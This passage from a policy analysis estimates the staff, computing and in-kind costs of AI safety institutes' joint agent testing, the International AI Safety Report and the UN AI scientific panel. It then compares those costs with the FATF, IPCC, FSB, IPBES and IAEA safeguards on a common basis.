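Computing makes up less than 4% of the total in every case. Most of the computing went on the hacking tests, in which two models made ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. The institutes then repeated the tests with different settings. The models made 23,400 attempts if the institutes ran nine variations in full, except for one combination for which Seah and colleagues have no data.

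Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), or 5 million in one variation. Together, the attempts could have used at most about 63 billion tokens. Many stopped far earlier, so the middle estimate assumes 20 billion tokens at $0.40 per million, or $8,000. The other $12,000 is an allowance for Singapore's part of the exercise, the French and Korean variations, and servers.

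The institutes could probably have spent less on computing without learning much less. Seah and colleagues found that ten attempts reduced the uncertainty little more than five did, and that doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. But halving the $20,000 computing bill would save only $10,000, compared with staff costs of about $760,000. More capable models that work on a task for days could change the balance between computing and staff costs.

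These figures exclude fares, any planning before February 2025, and work on the full report after July. Some of the 70 people may also have helped for only a day or two. The Singaporean and Korean institutes ran a joint evaluation of a question from the exercise, how agents mishandle sensitive data in routine use (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026). The cost of that evaluation is separate, though the institutes could have reused some of the earlier work.

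### Why the institutes' whole budgets are too much to count

The combined budgets of all the institutes that took part are a poor substitute for time records. They put a ceiling on what the institutes could have spent on the exercise, but that ceiling is far above the likely cost. Suppose an institute has 100 staff and spends $20 million a year. If eight of them gave a fifth of their time for 16 weeks, their work would cost about $116,000, or 0.6% of the institute's budget.

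The rest pays for work that governments want for their own purposes, such as testing models and advising ministers, and most of that work would continue if the network closed. Some of the joint work also has national uses. For instance, the British institute developed the statistical method for the hacking tests and can use it in its own evaluations, so only part of the development cost is an additional cost of the network.

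The national institutes' budgets, used as an upper limit on the cost, can also miss donated work. Australia drew on researchers from the national science agency CSIRO, the University of New South Wales and three other organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The Australian government's accounts include the cost of their time if it paid them, but the institutes' budgets leave out any time their employers donated.

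The network could get a much better cost figure if each institute reported staff hours and tokens with its results. This would be a modest addition, since members already discuss what evaluators should disclose and how to set priorities when time, computing and access are limited.

### Computing and access from companies

Access to an unreleased model differs from other in-kind contributions because only the developer can provide it, whereas anyone can download an open model and pay for the computers to run it. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They could have hired more testers or rented more computers, but they could only have got the model from Anthropic.

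At an assumed list price of $5 per million tokens, computing credits for the 20 billion tokens in the middle estimate would be worth $100,000, compared with $8,000 for the open models. The donating company's own cost is probably lower, so valuing credits at list price could make a donation look generous when it cost the company little.

Early access to a company's models has no replacement cost in the usual sense, so it is better to report it without a monetary value, by listing the number of models, the days of access, the safeguards the company switched off, and the staff it assigned to help. Those staff members' hours can be priced like anyone else's and listed separately from government contributions. The company also benefits, because it receives a safety test it would otherwise have to carry out or buy.

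The conflict of interest is more serious than the accounting problem. A company that supplies access voluntarily can limit the time, exclude some tests or refuse the next request, so an institute that wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid offending its developer. The UN faced a similar conflict when officers on governments' payrolls checked what it owed to governments, but it could replace them with staff it paid itself. More money would not solve an AI institute's conflict as easily, because it would not give the institute a right to test an unreleased model, though a law or a binding agreement could.

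The joint test largely avoided this difficulty in its hacking part by using two open models. Those results therefore covered models that outsiders could already examine, which may not be the ones governments most need to understand.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The authors review published research, so they need little computing and run no joint tests.

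The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report credits 96 experts. About 30 of them wrote the text, including a scientific lead and a lead writer. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, and about 32 senior advisers commented. Companies and civil society groups reviewed drafts. The author list gives names and affiliations, but not pay or hours.

The estimate therefore assumes that the writers and secretariat were paid and everyone else was not. It covers the eight months between the interim report of May 2024 and the full edition. The time shares, the secretariat's size and the number of outside reviewers are all assumptions. Each working year costs $100,000 in the low case and $200,000 in the high case.

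| Group | Low assumption | Working years | High assumption | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lead writers | Full time | 1.3 | Full time | 1.3 |
| 28 other writers | 10% of their time | 1.9 | 40% of their time | 7.5 |
| Secretariat | 5 people full time | 3.3 | 10 people full time | 6.7 |
| **Paid work** | | **6.5** | | **15.5** |
| Chair | 10% of his time | 0.1 | 30% of his time | 0.2 |
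| 33 government and other nominees | 3 days each | 0.5 | 10 days each | 1.5 |
| 32 senior advisers | 2 days each | 0.3 | 8 days each | 1.2 |
| 30 outside reviewers | 1 day each | 0.1 | 4 days each | 0.5 |
| **Unpaid work** | | **1.0** | | **3.4** |
| **Total cost** | | **$0.7m** | | **$3.8m** |

The paid work would cost $0.7–3.1 million and the unpaid work $0.1–0.7 million. On these assumptions, the report depends much less on donated time than the IPCC does. Authors gave an estimated 136 person-years to one IPCC report, whereas everyone involved in this report together worked about 7 to 19 person-years.

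The unpaid share depends heavily on who paid the writers. If the 28 writers other than the leads worked on university salaries or in their spare time, unpaid work would rise from 13–18% of the total to 38–58%. The total would stay the same, because the hourly prices in the table don't depend on who pays. A list of paid roles in the next edition would settle the question.

Outside reviewers from AI companies create a smaller version of the conflict over access. They know things about their companies' products that academics do not, but they have an interest in how the report describes the risks. The total cost should include their time, preferably on a separate line.

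### The UN panel and "existing resources"

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025 and set out its terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year, with shorter briefs if they choose. They must commit to taking part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, but the resolution doesn't mention pay. The panel reviews existing research, so it has little need to run tests.

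Under the main budget provision, the Secretary-General is to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", using staff from across the UN system. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions and requires donors' contributions to be public. That should make cash gifts easier to trace than the IPCC's support units, although a company that gives money to the panel has an obvious interest in its findings. Members must disclose conflicts of interest as candidates and throughout their term.

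The UN normally publishes a statement of budget implications when a resolution needs new money. In 2024, its budget committee considered five draft resolutions with a combined cost of nearly $800,000, including one to create a 21-member scientific panel, according to *Delegates in Fifth Committee Consider 2025 Programme Budget Implications of Draft Resolutions*. A UN press summary of the meeting that adopted the AI resolution mentions no such statement for the AI panel. The summary is not an official record, so a statement may exist, but the phrase "existing resources" suggests that member states did not expect to approve more money.

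Those resources were modest. The resolution names the UN's digital technology office, which reports to the Secretary-General, and an inter-agency working group on AI as sources of support. The office's predecessor had 11 positions in November 2024, two of them vacant, and had received $5.3 million in voluntary contributions since January 2021. The largest donors were the European Union, with $1.8 million, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, with $1.5 million. These figures come from the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). ITU and UNESCO run the working group's secretariat with money from outside their regular budgets. "Existing resources" can therefore include voluntary gifts made for other work.

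The table below estimates the panel's cost for one year. It assumes $196,000 for each support post, the average for the digital office's 16 posts in the UN's 2026 request. It values members' time at $100,000 or $200,000 a year.

| One year of the UN panel | Low assumption | Cost | High assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members | 10% of their time | $0.4m | 20% of their time | $1.6m |
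| Support staff | 3 posts | $0.6m | 8 posts | $1.6m |
| Members' travel | 1 meeting, $3,750 each | $0.15m | 3 meetings, $5,000 each | $0.6m |
| **Total** | | **$1.1m** | | **$3.8m** |

If existing employees set aside other tasks to do the support work, none of the staff cost would appear as new spending. The estimate omits translation, meeting services, and the separate annual conference on AI governance that the same staff support.

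Choosing the members also took time. More than 2,600 people applied, and ITU, UNESCO and the digital office reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. At half an hour per candidate, the review would have taken 1,300 hours. If each candidate spent four hours applying, together they spent almost six working years. Spread over the three-year term, that is two years of work annually, or up to half of what the members contribute in the low case. Most of this time came from people who never joined the panel, so it is a system-wide cost.

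The United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and requested a recorded vote on it, according to a UN press summary. The panel has since produced a preliminary report, which the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, according to a UN transcript of their briefing to the General Assembly. Since Bengio also chairs the Safety Report, an analyst who adds up the two bodies' costs must divide Bengio's working year between them.

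### What proposals for an AI agency leave unpriced

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, suggests that the most powerful AI systems will eventually need "something like an IAEA", an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. The essay gives no budget. Neither the IAEA's safeguards budget nor its total budget would be a good estimate of the cost, because both leave out the work countries do at home, and an AI agency would need different equipment and specialists.

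Budget requests for the UN's digital office show the price of the other common model, a small secretariat. UN officials described it to the advisory committee as a "small, strategic office". The Secretary-General requested $2,691,700 for 2025 and $3,436,900 for 2026. The 2025 request covered 16 posts, consultants, staff travel, equipment and office costs. It did not cover testing, computing for tests, or pay or fares for outside experts.

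Six of the 16 posts were already paid for by voluntary funding, so moving them to the regular budget would have raised the headline figure without adding staff. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions supported those six and advised against the ten new ones. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, member states then approved $2.9 million of the $8.5 million requested, and seven posts, for the entire Pact for the Future, the wider agreement behind the office. The digital office can therefore have received at most seven of its 16 posts.

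Even the office's full budget request for 2025 would not have paid for much technical work. The joint test of July 2025, at the middle estimate of $0.78 million, would have used 29% of it.

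## Network bodies and the IAEA compared on the same basis

A government choosing between a small secretariat and an inspectorate will probably look first at what existing ones spend. On published figures, IAEA safeguards cost about 11 times as much as the FATF and 37 times as much as IPBES. A fair comparison also has to include what the budgets leave out, which is most of the work on evaluations for the FATF, and gifts, most of the IAEA's administration and the work of national authorities for safeguards.

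### The common table

The table converts the estimates for the five bodies into euros for roughly 2026, at assumed rates of $1.15 and 0.92 Swiss francs to the euro. These match the rate of 0.8 francs to the dollar used for the IPCC's authors. The IAEA uses a planning rate of one dollar to the euro in its budget, but converting the safeguards budget into dollars at that rate would give a figure 13% lower than the rate assumed here.

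The IPCC's headline figure is the spending it expects in 2026, the FSB's covers the year to March 2026, and the FATF's is its 2025 budget. The IPBES figures are yearly averages for 2019 and 2020, with an assumed 30% added for inflation. For the IAEA, the table applies the ratios from 2022 to the 2026 safeguards budget, which assumes that gifts and national work have grown at the same pace as the budget.

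| Millions of euros, about 2026 | Headline budget | Body-level cost | System-wide cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES | 4.6 | 10–13 | Not known |
| IPCC | 9.6 | 18–23 | Not known |
| FSB | 16.5 | 22–58 | Not known |
| FATF | 15.4 | 20–36 | 22–76 |
| IAEA safeguards | 172.4 | 276–309 | 346–557 |

Costs in the second column are 2.1–2.7 times those in the first for IPBES, 1.9–2.4 times for the IPCC, 1.3–3.5 times for the FSB, 1.3–2.3 times for the FATF and 1.6–1.8 times for the IAEA. Counting the work of states and firms then adds 9–115% to the FATF's body-level cost and 25–80% to the IAEA's.

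The rows still use different rates for people's time. A year of an expert's work costs about €59,000 in the IPBES row but up to €253,000 in the FSB row. If every donated year cost €80,000–130,000, the range used for the FATF, the body-level cost would be €11–20 million for IPBES, €22–31 million for the IPCC and €20–39 million for the FSB. The IPCC, the FSB and the FATF would then cost roughly the same, although the FSB's headline figure is 70% higher than the IPCC's.

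The rows also differ in the work they include. The FSB estimate includes officials in working groups, but the FATF row covers only time spent on meetings and evaluations. It omits the members' experts who serve on project teams, which draft changes to the FATF's standards and report on new risks. Adding thirty full-time equivalents for them, the middle estimate for the FSB's working groups, would raise the FATF row by €2.4–3.9 million. Gómez Muñoz also counts more than 840 contributions from academics, companies and think tanks to the FATF's analysis of risks. At two days each, they would add nearly eight working years.

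The IAEA row omits a cost of employing staff directly. At the end of 2023 the agency owed an estimated €409 million in future health insurance for former officials and had set nothing aside for it. If safeguards account for 39% of that sum, as they do of the operating budget, their share is about €160 million. Spread over 25 years, this would add around €6 million a year. A network body leaves most such costs to its experts' home employers.

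### Correcting only one side

Supporters of a network body may add its free labour and compare the total with the IAEA's published budget, which would not put the two on the same basis. The next table shows how many times more IAEA safeguards appear to cost under each approach.

| Compared with | Headline budgets | Only the network body corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES, body-level | 37 | 14–18 | 22–32 |
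| IPCC, body-level | 18 | 8–9 | 12–17 |
| FSB, body-level | 10 | 3–8 | 5–14 |
| FATF, body-level | 11 | 5–9 | 8–16 |
| FATF, system-wide | 11 | 2–8 | 5–26 |

The one-sided method makes the ratio 38–44% too low at body level and 50–69% too low system-wide for every network body, because the IAEA's headline budget leaves out those shares of its own cost. At the FATF's highest system-wide cost, for example, the method makes the IAEA seem to cost little more than twice as much as the FATF. When both are counted on the same basis, the IAEA costs at least four and a half times as much.

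Correcting both sides clearly narrows the gap for IPBES and slightly narrows it for the IPCC. For the FSB and the FATF, the headline ratio falls inside the corrected range, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the published budgets suggest.

The headline ratio of 11 is close to the corrected one partly by luck, because two omissions partly cancel out, so the match does not justify using headline figures. Adding the missing administration and voluntary cash to the safeguards budget brings it to about €250 million, or 16 times the FATF's budget. Adding free work to both sides then brings the ratio down to 8–16.

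### What an evaluation would have to cost

The FATF and IAEA safeguards are the only two bodies in the table with an estimate of system-wide cost. A break-even test offers a way to compare them without relying on the most uncertain part of the FATF's, the cost of national preparation. It works out how much each evaluation would have to cost national authorities and firms for the FATF to be as expensive as the safeguards budget. At six to nine evaluations a year:

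(€172.4m − €15.4m) ÷ 9 = €17.4 million

(€172.4m − €15.4m) ÷ 6 = €26.2 million

The earlier estimate was €0.7–5.6 million per evaluation. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the lower break-even figure.

Equality looks unlikely when the money is converted into staff. A complete evaluation takes up to 18 months, according to the FATF. At €130,000 per working year, €17.4–26.2 million would pay for about 90 to 134 people working full time for all 18 months. Canada, whose evaluation the FATF adopted in June 2026, might conceivably come close if its many federal and provincial agencies all took part. But members also include Iceland, which has a population of about 400,000, so an average of €17 million across large and small members is not plausible.

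The test also counts the FATF's whole budget as the cost of evaluations, although some of it pays for other work. In October 2025, for example, members agreed on a study of how criminals could use AI, and guidance on recovering criminal assets was due the following month (FATF, 2025). Counting only the roughly €5 million spent on evaluations would raise the break-even figure by just €1–2 million.

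This version favours the FATF's critics because it adds national costs on one side only. If the comparison used the IAEA's full system-wide cost and included delegates' time and unpaid secondees for the FATF, the national cost of each evaluation would have to be €35–90 million.

The result is much closer if the comparison also covers the regional bodies. Adding their 16 evaluations a year, excluding the two conducted jointly with the FATF, lowers the one-sided break-even to €6.3–7.1 million. The regional secretariats' budgets would also have to be subtracted. If they totalled €20 million, the break-even would fall to €5.5–6.2 million, close to the high estimate for a single evaluation. However, many of the countries evaluated are small, so the average cost is probably well below that estimate. The comparison also still omits national spending on nuclear safeguards.

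Including what banks spend on customer checks would easily raise the network bodies' total to the IAEA's, but under the same rule the IAEA's total would have to include everything nuclear operators spend on tracking and protecting their material.

### What the money buys

Even if two bodies cost the same, they would not necessarily check the same things, or check them equally well.

| Body | What it produces | How often | What it examines directly |
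|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES and IPCC | Reports on the state of research | Typically about three years for each report | Published studies |
| FSB | Policy recommendations and reviews | Throughout the year | Members' rules and reports |
| FATF | A judgement on a country's system | Every six years | Documents, case files and interviews |
| IAEA safeguards | Conclusions about nuclear material | More than 3,000 activities a year | Records, material, samples and camera images |

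The scientific panels do not check whether countries keep their promises. The FSB reviews how members apply its policies, but says its decisions are not binding. More money might improve the reports of any of these three bodies, but it would not give them inspectors or a right of access.

The FATF comes closer to an inspectorate because its assessors visit the country and test its claims. But its report on Italy describes the system as it was during a visit nine or ten months before publication. One of its findings, "sophisticated coordination" among Italian agencies, is a judgement about institutions, and a later visit might be needed to find out whether the coordination had lasted.

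Nuclear inspectors can attach numbers to some of what they check. Suppose a plant has 1,000 containers, 10 of which hold less uranium than its records show. If inspectors choose containers at random and their measurements always reveal a shortage, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − share of containers measured)^10

Measuring 100 containers gives a 65% chance of detection, and measuring 200 gives 89%. An inspectorate can therefore estimate how much its chance of detection rises with more measurements. Real inspections are harder, because instruments make errors and a state might hide material that it never declared. The FATF has no equivalent calculation, because nobody has a complete list of criminal payments to sample.

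Spending per country also reflects these different tasks. Including the secretariat's work, an FATF evaluation costs about €1.3–6.4 million, or €0.2–1.1 million a year over the six-year cycle. Dividing the system-wide cost of safeguards among the 89 or so states with more than small quantities of nuclear material gives €3.9–6.3 million per state a year. If the FATF spent that much on every member, it could review them nearly every year and speak to many more people. It still would not monitor every bank account between visits the way the IAEA uses cameras to monitor nuclear material, and few governments would want it to.

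An inspectorate with a large budget might count uranium accurately but be badly suited to judging whether prosecutors and tax officials cooperate. A few experienced prosecutors from other countries may be more useful for that than hundreds of measurements.

### Who pays and what the records show

This table includes the European Medicines Agency and the UN peacekeeping department because the agency has the best evidence about time and the UN has the best evidence about price. The common table omits them because neither has comparable figures for all three of its columns.

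| Body | Who pays for most of the work outside the budget | Best records | Weakest part of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES | Experts and their employers | Number of experts and itemised gifts | Share of their time |
| IPCC | Authors' employers and host governments | Number of authors and some host payments | Hours, and the cost of most support units |
| FSB | Member authorities and the BIS | Audited staff costs | Time in working groups |
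| FATF | Assessed states | Budget and attendance | National preparation |
| IAEA safeguards | Governments and nuclear operators | Budget and cash gifts | Extra work at plants |
| European Medicines Agency | National authorities, for the unpaid part | Recorded hours and declared costs | General work outside procedures |
| UN peacekeeping department | Governments, until the phase-out | Number of officers and price of posts | How many posts the work needed |

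All seven keep better records of cash and people than of time. Their records also get worse the further the work is from the secretariat, because the people doing it work for employers that have no reason to report to the international body.

The share of the cost that is additional also differs. Nuclear operators would keep most of their records anyway, whereas a country under FATF evaluation does much of its preparation only because assessors are coming.

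International bodies also spend some of their budgets on training for national authorities. The IAEA trains the national and regional authorities that run nuclear accounting systems, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes. The FATF trains national experts, not only those from its own members, to assess other countries. If a government listed the value of this training as a national cost, it would double-count money already in the international budget.

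The IAEA has reliable figures for most of its own spending, but the range for its system-wide cost is more than €200 million wide, wider than the whole FATF range. So although more of an inspectorate's costs pass through its accounts than a network body's do, its total cost is not necessarily better known.

### When a comparison of budgets is valid

Headline figures are useful to a finance ministry deciding whether to join or create an international body, because they show how much money the body must raise. Free labour cannot pay for translators or air fares. The IPCC could run out of cash in 2028 even if every author kept working, and adding the value of authors' time to its budget would hide that risk.

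The common table can be used this way if both figures cover the same items. For safeguards, the figure to use is the €250 million in cash. The FATF needs to raise €15.4 million, and if a third of that still comes from voluntary gifts, as in 2023–24, membership fees have to bring in about €10 million. The FATF bases those fees on the size of each member's economy, and ministers agreed in April 2024 to increase its core funding. The FSB's headline figure is less useful here because the BIS covers almost all of it, and a new body without such a host would have to find the money elsewhere.

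Budgeted money also may not arrive. When the EU commented on the IAEA's 2025 accounts, unpaid contributions to the regular budget had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessment. This is more than two and a half times the combined headline budgets of the four network bodies. A body that pays its own inspectors is more exposed to late payment than one whose experts remain on other employers' payrolls.

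Critics of budget comparisons are right that headline figures do not show what a function costs the world. The ratio of IAEA safeguards costs to IPBES costs falls from 37 in the headline figures to 22–32 at body level, and the system-wide cost of IPBES is unknown. For the FATF, the system-wide ratio could be from about 5 to 26. The midpoints of the two ranges give a ratio of about 9, close to the headline ratio of 11, but the uncertainty is too large for this agreement to mean much.

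Budgets are an even poorer guide to the number of skilled people a function needs. The FATF has 86 staff. Adding assessors, reviewers, delegates and the additional work of assessed countries and firms brings the total to the equivalent of about 160 to 520 full-time people. If the safeguards department has 900 staff, as assumed in estimating its office space, the additional work of plants and national authorities brings its total to about 1,050 to 1,880. The department has more than ten times as many staff as the FATF, but its total may be anywhere from twice to nearly twelve times the FATF's.

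Counting contributed staff time matters most where qualified people are scarce. A government could double its payment to the IPCC in one budget, but the panel's 664 authors already contribute about as much time as 100 full-time researchers, and more cash would not quickly produce another 100 with the same knowledge. A planner who estimated staffing needs from the IPCC's budget would miss nearly all of these people, because most of the money goes on travel.
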